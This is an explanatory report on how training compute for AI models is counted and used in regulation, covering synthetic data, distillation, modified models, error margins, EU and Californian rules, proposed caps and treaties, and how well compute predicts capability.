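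The industry submission proposed that the Commission exclude all compute used to generate synthetic data from the count. It argued that this compute has no direct connection with the data that reaches the final training mixture. Developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset, and the submission called it "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the portion they keep.

The final guidelines kept the requirement but don't make developers isolate that portion. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10. To calculate the total, the developer needs only the size of the generating model and the number of tokens it produced, which job logs normally show. If the text came from another company's model, the developer can estimate the compute from the invoice.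 Casper and colleagues compare this with financial accounting, where companies routinely estimate the "fair value" of assets that have no exact price.

An itemised report would also let a regulator judge each estimate separately. M's developer could list 50 units for training B with a small margin of error, and 10 units for T's text with a much larger one. Even if the estimate for T's text were wrong by half, M's total of 65 would be wrong by only 5, or about 8%.

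The objection is stronger for text that nobody generated for training. A company might train its next model on conversations that customers had with the previous one. The AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company ran the previous model to serve customers, so the compute behind those conversations may not count, though it would if the company had produced identical conversations for training. Datasets that several teams built over several years, for several models, raise similar questions about purpose. Answering them requires records of why people generated the data, not just a token count.

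The narrow definition is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts each problem 64 times and the developer trains it on the 8 most instructive attempts. Per parameter, and per token of an average attempt, generating the 64 attempts takes 64 × 2 = 128 operations and training on the 8 takes 8 × 6 = 48. The cumulative figure should include all 176, since the attempts are a kind of private synthetic data. It is less clear whether the 128 "directly" contribute to weight updates. If they do not, the Commission's two definitions would give figures that differ by a factor of more than three for this stage of training.

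### The distillation loophole

Training a model on a teacher model's outputs can transfer much of what the teacher learned, using a small fraction of the compute that went into training the teacher. If the counting rule excludes the teacher's training, a developer can use a large amount of compute to train a model that it never sells, distil it into a smaller one, and report only the compute used for the smaller one.

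Suppose a laboratory trains a model T with 200 units of compute and keeps it private. It then uses 3 units to generate text with T and 4 units to train a student model on that text. The student embodies 207 units, but the Commission's cumulative figure for it is 7, which is below the 10-unit threshold for systemic risk. The student's training passes alone use 4 units.

The annex gives no reason for leaving out the teacher, but several are possible. The developer may not know how much compute went into another company's model. The student may also be much weaker than its teacher, in which case a figure of 207 units would exaggerate the student's abilities. And if the teacher is on the market, its developer already has to account for it.

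The last reason fails when the teacher is private, but EU law may sometimes cover such a teacher on other grounds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can place a model on the market just by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product. Someone could argue that T is essential to a student that the laboratory sells in Europe. The guidelines don't specify whether training a student counts as such a process.

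Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3's $6 million budget as an example of a large omission, but DeepSeek's own papers give this limited support. The V3 technical report prices 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each, or about $5.6 million, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It also confirms that DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to produce reasoning examples for V3's last stage of training. But the R1 paper explains that DeepSeek made the published R1 by further training V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3. DeepSeek later put this further training at about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the V3 figure.

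So the teacher and student may have shared nearly all of their ancestry. If the internal R1 model also started from V3-Base, including it adds only about 5% to V3's total when each computation is counted once, plus whatever compute R1 used to generate the examples. If it started from an older model, that model's training would count in full. The design-based formula puts V3's own training at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (37 billion parameters active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens). V3's embodied compute would need to be about three times that figure to reach the EU's threshold. The DeepSeek case shows that developers can leave a teacher out of a headline figure, but it does not show that the omission was large.

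The RAISE Act as first passed covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. An inspector applying that clause would need to know whether the teacher was above the main threshold, but not by how much. Distillation can cost much less than $5 million, however, so the clause could miss a very capable student.

### Who answers for a modified model

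When a company builds on someone else's model, the EU's rules include that model's compute in the total, but the company doesn't necessarily take on a developer's legal duties. The European Commission treats the company as the modified model's provider (the party with those duties) only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

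The Commission chose a ratio because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed FLOP limit, a small change to a very large model could count as major while a thorough reworking of a small one might not.

Suppose an outside company made M from B. By the Commission's cumulative count, B used 60 units, so the limit is 20. The company added only 5, so it would not become a provider. But if it doesn't know B's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 units, which the company's 5 units exceed. The company could therefore take on the EU's strictest duties because B's developer didn't disclose B's training compute.

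The industry submission pointed out that the EU's draft code of practice would have developers disclose training compute to regulators but not to the companies that build on their models. It also opposed a test in the consultation draft that added the original model's compute to the modification's. Under that test, a trivial change by a small company could have pushed a model from just below 10^25 FLOP to just above it, making the company responsible for a model with systemic risk. The final guidelines replace the test with the ratio.

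A threshold of one third is high. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1, a leading reasoning model, with about 5% more compute, and an outside company that did the same would have been far below the threshold. Because the ratio is only an indicator, the Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, but it would have to examine the model itself.

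Modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 30% to a model's compute, the final model has 1.3^3, or about 2.2, times the compute of the original. But if each company compares its own work with the model it started from, none passes one third. Casper and colleagues mention another approach. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 had a separate threshold for further work on models the bill already covered. They see the appeal, because modest further training can substantially change what a very capable model can do, but they make no recommendation.

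### Precision, recomputation and error

The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission count a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one. The Forum does so because it considers the number of operations most important in determining capabilities, though it acknowledges that the underlying workload varies with precision. Dalrymple's weights reflect that workload. Under a cap measured in his standard FLOP, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 4-bit multiplications could perform 71% more of them (1.2 / 0.7 ≈ 1.71), whereas under equal counting the switch would not raise the number allowed.

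Equal counting is simpler, but developers who estimate from hardware still need to know which number formats they used. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That peak speed is for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same GPU-hours and utilisation would give about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

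The AI Act's threshold refers to floating-point operations, but chips can also calculate with integers (whole numbers). California's definition and the Forum's brief both include integer operations, so developers could not reduce their totals under either definition by switching to integers.

Recomputation can change M's total more than T's synthetic text does. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. If M's developer did this throughout, the 55 units of training passes would become about 73, an increase of 18, compared with 10 for T's text.

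The Forum and the Commission both exclude the extra operations a developer runs when short of memory. They have a good argument, since the developer would get the same model by buying more memory. Casper and colleagues would count these operations, along with multiplications by zero, which are common in some training methods. They worry that each exemption gives developers another way to hide work. Counting everything the hardware does would also make a report easier to compare with the chips' running time, but it would give two identical models different totals if one developer was short of memory.

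The Forum allows a 5% margin of error for deliberate simplifications, such as ignoring some of the network's smaller components, while the Commission's 30% margin covers every source of uncertainty in the developer's best estimate. Developers who notify the Commission must still give the total to two significant figures.

Near a threshold, a 30% margin can exceed the total of the disputed items. If every figure in the invented family were a sixth as large, the Commission's cumulative count for M would be 10.8 units, above the EU's 10-unit threshold, and the training passes alone would come to 9.2, below it. A developer who reported 9.2 would have a margin of nearly 2.8 units, more than the 1.7 that went into T's text. The guidelines require the developer to include that text, but a regulator could not tell from the total alone that it was missing, whereas an itemised report would have a blank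 line for synthetic data.

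## What governments would use the record for

The choice of counting rule and the accuracy of the figures matter more for some uses than for others. A 30% error is harmless when a government wants to learn that a company is planning an unusually large training run, but it could hide several forbidden runs when the figures are meant to reassure a rival country.

### Duties above a threshold

Governments already use training compute to decide which developers have extra legal duties. A regulator needs only one figure per model for this, and only has to know whether it is above or below the threshold. With the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, a report is inconclusive for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if it lies between about 0.77 × 10^26 and 1.43 × 10^26. Mistakes within that range are also fairly minor, because they lead a developer to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork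 or to skip some that was required.

Compute is often only one of the tests for whether a rule applies. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), so a start-up could train a model with well over 10^26 FLOP and have few duties under the law. In *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on two new Californian bills, Mowshowitz reports that one of them, AB 1, would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Model M from the invented family has 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP by California's count, so it would exceed the proposed threshold but not the current one.

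Whether regulators need to count the compute used to train a model's ancestors, such as its teacher models, depends on why the law imposes a duty. If the law is meant to identify dangerous models, leaving out teacher models lets developers use distillation to stay below the threshold. If it is meant to apply to developers rich enough to afford proper testing, a developer's own spending is a better guide and the ancestors are irrelevant.

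### Early warning of large projects

A second purpose of SB 53, based on its findings, is to track the frontier of AI research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). For this, a forecast before training is much more useful than an exact, audited total after the model's release. If officials know that a company will soon train a model with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they can ask about its safety plans and arrange tests.

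Aguirre proposes a database for this purpose in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. Companies operating in the United States would register every training run that they estimate at more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, included a weaker version of this requirement, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The main reporting proposal in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* covers models that exceed 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. A standards body would first write detailed rules for counting. Developers would then send a regulator documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. The requirements would become stricter in stages until every output carried a cryptographically attested figure for its total FLOP and its FLOP/s. Developers would also estimate the energy and money used to generate each output.

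Quarterly reports are too slow for early warning. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 operations in a little over two days, 10^26 in 23 days, and almost 4 × 10^26 in a full quarter. A developer could therefore start, finish and release a very large model between two reports. The database would avoid this problem if companies had to register before training began.

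The attested compute totals at the end of Aguirre's path would help developers as well as regulators. A company that trains a model on the outputs of another company's model would receive that model's total with the text, instead of having to guess it.

Ancestor models rarely matter for early warning, because most of the compute behind a very large project is used in the project itself. The exception is a small project that builds on a large one, as DeepSeek's R1 built on V3-Base. A government that watched only for large training runs would have noticed V3-Base but not the further training that turned it into R1.

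### Caps on training and speed

Aguirre proposes that governments forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including training, and any AI system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats both numbers as starting points. Because the first cap applies to outputs and not just to new training runs, a company could not keep using a model that was already over the limit when the cap took effect.

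Together, the caps would also limit how long an AI agent could keep working from its own notes, because the computation behind the notes counts towards every later output that depends on them. Suppose an agent's model has a Training Compute of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the agent runs at the maximum permitted speed. It would use up the remaining 10^26 FLOP in 10^6 seconds, which is less than 12 days. Its operator would then have to delete the notes or get a person to rewrite them substantially. Aguirre doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his definitions.

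A cap needs more accurate figures than a threshold because all the leading developers would want to train as close to the limit as possible, where errors matter most. Regulators could require the reported figure plus its margin of error to stay below 10^27 FLOP. A developer with a 30% margin could then report at most 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and one with a 5% margin could report 9.5 × 10^26. The second developer could use 24% more compute, so developers would have a strong incentive to keep good records.

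The cap has to count the compute used to train a model's ancestors. If it applied only to a model's own training run, a developer could legally train a teacher with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, use the teacher's outputs to train a successor with another 9 × 10^26, and repeat the process indefinitely. But counting ancestors too strictly would put even tiny models over the cap. In the earlier example of AI text on the web, any model trained on an ordinary crawl would inherit 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

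Dalrymple proposes two thresholds, both measured in embodied compute. Above one of them, the *Frontier threshold*, state or international inspectors must oversee the training run while it is in progress. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Inspectors must have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. Dalrymple also wants them to have experience with frontier AI, but few people are likely to meet both conditions.

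Developers may not start a run above the *Horizon threshold* unless a supermajority of an international expert board finds the safety case convincing and the representatives of every party to the rules agree. Both thresholds apply to planned runs, so a developer needs the compute totals of the model's ancestors before training starts.

Dalrymple's lines would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow the end of a pause. The expert board would lower them by a vote, under a fast but formal procedure, when someone found a way to get more from the same compute. If the daily increase were 0.1%, the lines would double in about 23 months. A discovery that halved the compute needed for a given level of performance would justify halving the lines at once, which would cancel those 23 months of increases. A run that was legal when it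 began could therefore be over the line before it finished.

Aguirre would have an international agency and the countries that sign its founding agreement adjust the cap. They could lower it to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to provable safety. If these institutions stopped working, Dalrymple's limits would keep rising, while Aguirre's cap would stay the same.

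In Aguirre's example timetable, the cap comes before the record that would support it. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, then set up the database and hardware requirements over the following year or so. Until those were in place, the cap would depend on the developers' own estimates.

### Protection from strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas ordinary fault-based liability makes it pay only if it was careless. Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. The liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Executives and board members would be personally liable in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

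Developers could return to fault-based liability through several safe harbours. One is for models below a compute limit, which Aguirre puts at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference. To use it, a developer needs only "credible estimates" of the model's Training Compute and maximum inference rate. Other safe harbours cover systems that are weak, narrow, largely unable to act without human involvement, or demonstrably safe.

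Rough figures are fine for most small models. A developer whose model embodies 10^24 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still qualify for the safe harbour. However, Aguirre's definition of Training Compute includes a model's ancestors, so anyone who builds on a large model must also count the compute used to make it. In the invented family, the company that made F1 used only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but F1 embodies 2.62 × 10^26. This is over the limit, so the company would need another safe harbour. Under California's counting rule, F1 would have 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit.

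The developer needs only upper bounds for its model's ancestors, not exact figures. The owner of a private teacher model could certify that the model embodies less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP without revealing anything more precise, and its customers could add that bound to their own compute. Upper bounds also work when a model's parents share ancestors. Adding the parents' totals may count some computation twice, but if the sum is below the limit, the true figure must be too.

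Developers would have to keep these records for a long time, because a court might examine an estimate years after training, once someone has been harmed. A compute graph could also help the court identify the companies that developed the model's ancestors. Whether the owner of a teacher model shares responsibility for what a student model does would be a separate legal question.

### Reassurance for treaty partners

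If two countries agree to a cap, each will want evidence that the other is obeying it. Accurate totals for declared models would not reveal an undeclared run, so each government has to show that it can account for nearly all the computation its large clusters could have performed.

Detecting a forbidden training run from a country's declared total requires a small margin of error. Suppose a country has a million H100 chips running at 50% utilisation. In a year they perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, and a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 6% of that. A 30% error in the declared total could hide four such runs. Random errors in many separate declarations would partly cancel out, but a shared error, such as a mistaken assumption about utilisation, would not.

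Partners also need the information early enough to respond to it. In Aguirre's scheme, whoever has custody of the chips would at first report the chips' computation to a national regulator and to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later, the hardware would send its counts directly to the agency. Export controls would restrict access to advanced chips for countries outside the agreement.

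Aguirre argues that none of this requires mass surveillance. The advanced chip industry depends on a handful of large companies, and the chips could transmit usage readings without exposing any data or models. Operation counts could help enforce a limit on individual training runs, but they can't show that one run used another model's outputs. His cap on embodied compute also requires evidence of which earlier models contributed to a new one. One possible source he lists is cryptographic proof that particular code, data and amounts of compute went into a model.

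A model's ancestors can also be trained in a different country. One country could train a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and another could continue the training with 8 × 10^26 more. Neither country's records would show a breach, so the agency would have to combine the two sets of records.

### Limits on how developers divide their compute

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a newer proposal under which the largest AI developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Californian state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026 in response to the fear that AI systems will soon build more capable successors faster than people can check them.

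The most detailed analysis comes from supporters, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, who advised one of the bill's sponsors. They describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

- **A research cap.** Developers could use no more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
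- **A deployment lag.** For a set period after last changing a model's weights, a developer could sell the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

Both limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both every quarter, and from July 2027 it could add other limits or require a minimum share of compute for safety, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

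SB 27 tracks uses of compute, not the ancestry of models. Suppose a developer performs 1,000 units of computation in a month and reports 500 for research, 400 for customers and 100 for safety. A regulator can compare the 500 with the cap without knowing which models the developer trained or where their training data came from. Conversely, a regulator can't tell from M's embodied compute of 265 units how any company divided its compute. The same job logs could support both kinds of record, but only if each entry showed the job's purpose and the models involved. The deployment lag requires a third kind of record, showing when a model's weights last changed and what the developer has used it for since.

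Small errors matter for a percentage cap. If a developer understated its research by 30% and overstated everything else by 30%, a true research share of 60% would appear as 45%. Lifland and colleagues also warn that developers could choose the measuring method that suits them. For example, a developer might do its research on 100 older chips and serve customers with 50 newer ones that are twice as fast at 16-bit precision. Measured at 16-bit speed, research would take 50% of its compute. If the developer rated the newer chips at their 8-bit speed, which might be four times that of the older chips, the research share would fall to 33%, even though the machines did the same work.

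Lifland and colleagues note that the bill requires independent verification of monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and gives the regulator no auditing power in the meantime. Developers could also let start-ups use their models for AI research, and that research would not count towards the developers' own caps.

Ancestry could still affect who and what the bill covers. The limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Some of these small models might be students of a flagship model. Counting the flagship's training compute would remove their exemption, but it would not affect models that are efficient because of better algorithms.

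The bill is still far from becoming law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists faster routes, including an urgency clause that needs a two-thirds vote. Newsweek reports that a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

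### Incumbents and outdated limits

Mowshowitz argues that the Californian bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. He expects critics to make the common objection that such rules protect the largest AI companies from competition. His argument is mostly right for SB 27, which Becker expects to cover the five fastest-moving labs. Smaller rivals could spend up to $1 billion a year on frontier research before the bill affected them.

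Among the companies it covers, a percentage cap favours those with the most customers. Suppose research is capped at 50% of the compute a company uses, leaving safety work aside. A company whose customers use 100 units could use another 100 for research. A newer competitor whose customers use 20 units could use only 20 for research, even if it had bought enough chips for 100.

An absolute cap like Aguirre's at first stops the leaders and lets others catch up, but his other rules burden smaller companies. A company that fine-tunes a large model inherits the model's compute and may lose its protection from strict liability. As chips improve, the rules will also reach smaller and smaller clusters. Aguirre's reporting line of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, or 100 chips that are ten times as fast, and he admits that it could eventually cover single processors.

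He also concedes that limits may outlast the reasons for them. Better algorithms might make a lower cap necessary, or make compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on risks or capabilities. He argues that the caps would still provide valuable time.

The other proposals address the objection with regular reviews. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). SB 27 would allow changes every quarter. Officials would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a digest of the senator's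 press release.

Reviews can correct a threshold that has become too high or too low, but only if officials act on them. In 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to updating its threshold. Reviewing the threshold will not help if compute stops being a useful measure of risk. Lifland and colleagues see a weakness in SB 27's exemption for small models, which suggests that compute could already be a poor measure of risk on the day SB 27 takes effect.

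### Which purposes need a compute graph

| Purpose | Figure needed | Accuracy needed | When | Do ancestors matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above a threshold | Total for each model | About 30%, better near the line | During training | Yes, if the duties are meant to follow capability |
| Early warning | Planned compute for each project | Within a factor of two or three | Before training | Rarely |
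| Caps | Total and speed for each model and its outputs | A few per cent | Before and during training and use | Yes |
| Liability safe harbour | Upper bound for each model | Rough, if well below the limit | When claimed, and after any harm | Yes |
| Treaty assurance | All large-scale computation in a country | Unexplained remainder smaller than one forbidden run | Continuously | Yes, if the treaty caps embodied compute |
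| Division of compute | Share for each use, by developer | A few percentage points | Monthly | Only for deciding which models are exempt |

To enforce limits on how a developer divides its compute, governments need only that developer's totals for each use. For early warning, they need even less, just a forecast for each large project. They could start collecting both without deciding how far back to trace a model's ancestors. A treaty that limited only individual training runs would not need a compute graph either, as long as inspectors could rule out large undeclared runs.

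Caps on embodied compute, and any treaty built on them, require the full graph, with accurate figures for every ancestor that counts. The liability safe harbour also requires the graph, but upper bounds are enough. The safe harbour is therefore a good first use for a compute graph, because developers could begin with incomplete information and improve their figures only when a model came close to the limit.

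## How well compute predicts what a model can do

Most rules based on training compute treat it as a stand-in for danger, on the reasoning that models trained with more compute are usually more capable and more capable models can do more harm. Since officials can't examine every model closely, they can use compute to choose which to examine.

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this argument but concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (how badly it predicts text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. In a simple chain like this the correlations multiply, so if each were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5.

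### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how loss falls as developers add compute. A common form is:

L = F + a/P^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, and P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. Researchers fit the other terms to the results. F is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The returns to compute diminish steadily. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times as much compute, used well, cuts loss by about 11%.

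Loss doesn't directly measure ability, though. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that many abilities improve irregularly as models grow, and that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Regulators also need forecasts far beyond the existing data, where the laws are least reliable. Some abilities do improve fairly predictably, such as code generation, which has done so across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

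Part of the irregularity comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%. The steady improvement in single steps looks like a sudden jump in the final score.

Compute predicts average scores better than scores on particular tasks, according to Erben and colleagues. This is a problem for a regulator concerned about one specific ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

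The largest recent analysis of average scores is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They took 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and fitted their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

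The log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score after correcting for lucky guesses. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance among all 809 models, but it accounted for 77% of the performance of the top model in the first period and 88% in the last. These results are compatible because the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold, which far outweighed everything else. The 32% figure also partly reflects how the data were recorded. The 211 base models in the dataset underlie 770 leaderboard entries, and Mertens and colleagues generally gave a fine-tuned model the same token count as its base, so compute could not explain differences among models built on the same base.

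Two details weaken the result for the large models that thresholds target. The figure for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period, is an outsider's estimate, although compute remained the main driver when the researchers left such estimates out. Among the major developers' models, the coefficient was also lower for the larger half (0.47) than for the smaller half (1.10), so ten times the compute would raise a 50% score to only about 61% for the larger models, compared with 75% for the smaller ones.

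### Less compute for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an efficiency improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

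The estimates vary so much because there is little data. One method picks a test score, finds successive models that reached it with less compute, and fits a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by weighting the lines for different scores, but Epoch AI lists the median from the same analysis as 16× per year. A line fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies an improvement of 5^12 times per year, or more than 200 million times.

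The other method, which Mertens and colleagues used, fits one statistical model to all the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used both methods. Epoch AI lists the paper's results as a factor of about 6 per year from the statistical model and 10 from direct observation.

The rate determines how quickly a threshold goes out of date. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. A consumer graphics card performing 10^14 FLOP/s would complete 10^21 FLOP in about four months.

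| Yearly improvement | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^21 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 12 months | 5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 years |

Regulators could respond to the first change by lowering the threshold, but not to the last. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

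There is some evidence that small developers benefit less from these improvements than the table assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, much of the measured gain comes from building bigger models, and someone with a small cluster can't get that part of it. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

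Mertens and colleagues found the opposite pattern in released models, where small models had the largest gains. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Better training data could reconcile the two findings. Epoch AI argues that data probably accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, and that synthetic data and distillation are an important part of it. In that case, some of the compute that small models appear to save went into the larger models used to train them.

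### Compute used after pre-training

A model can also perform better by using more compute while it answers, for example by writing out its reasoning first or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would. Epoch AI estimates that training early models to reason at length was equivalent to using roughly 10 times as much training compute on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science.

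Adding this computation to the training total would not help predict what a model can do. Even 10 million tokens of reasoning would barely change a large model's Output Compute, Aguirre's total for all the computation behind an answer, though that reasoning may determine whether the answer is right. Erben and colleagues exclude inference by users from training compute because it happens after the developer has finished.

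Reinforcement learning has changed how developers divide training compute between pre-training and post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Erben and colleagues later cited an estimate of 20% for DeepSeek's R1, although DeepSeek's own figures suggest it was closer to 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests despite probably using less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

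GPT-5 is a counterexample to a common defence of compute thresholds, that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument, which described the years before GPT-5 well. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to this pattern, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception.

Some improvements need almost no training compute. A developer can connect a model to a search engine, let it run programs, or give it whole books to consult. Hooker notes that access to current information could matter most for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the risks that thresholds are often meant to catch. A small amount of extra training can also improve a model. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after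 training on synthetic data. This took about 2% of the model's original compute.

### From capability to risk

More capable models are riskier mainly because people can misuse them for harder and more harmful tasks, and because more people rely on them, so their failures affect more people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected.

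But capability also makes some accidents less likely, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there isn't enough data to tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. A FLOP count doesn't measure any of these factors, or the effect of safety training. Hooker points out that if risk is judged by compute alone, two models trained with the same amount are rated equally risky even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

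Compute thresholds are hard to choose, as the one for biological models shows. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon used six times that amount, but in Hooker's view it did not present a clearly different risk from earlier models. The lower threshold also did not cover other models with biological abilities, because most of their training data was not biological.

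### A filter or a measure?

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by size instead of compute. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which is a real gain but much smaller than the difference in parameters suggests.

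Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Officials can estimate compute before training begins, and a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. A model above the threshold would then get a proper evaluation, and the results would determine most of the precautions. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

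This defence has held up better than their view that only pre-training should count. A filter can still work with GPT-5 using less compute than GPT-4.5, as long as both are above the threshold. It fails only when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, which becomes more likely as efficiency improves. The defence also doesn't justify a cap, which forbids models on the basis of compute alone.

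Later evidence has been mixed for Hooker too. Mertens and colleagues confirmed that efficiency varies widely. After allowing for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With the same compute, the less efficient model might score 35% and the more efficient one 65%. But the same study found that compute drove progress at the frontier, at least before reasoning models, which it excluded. Hooker also worried that thresholds would have little effect because so few models reached them. By 2026 the EU had the opposite problem, with tens of models about to pass its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

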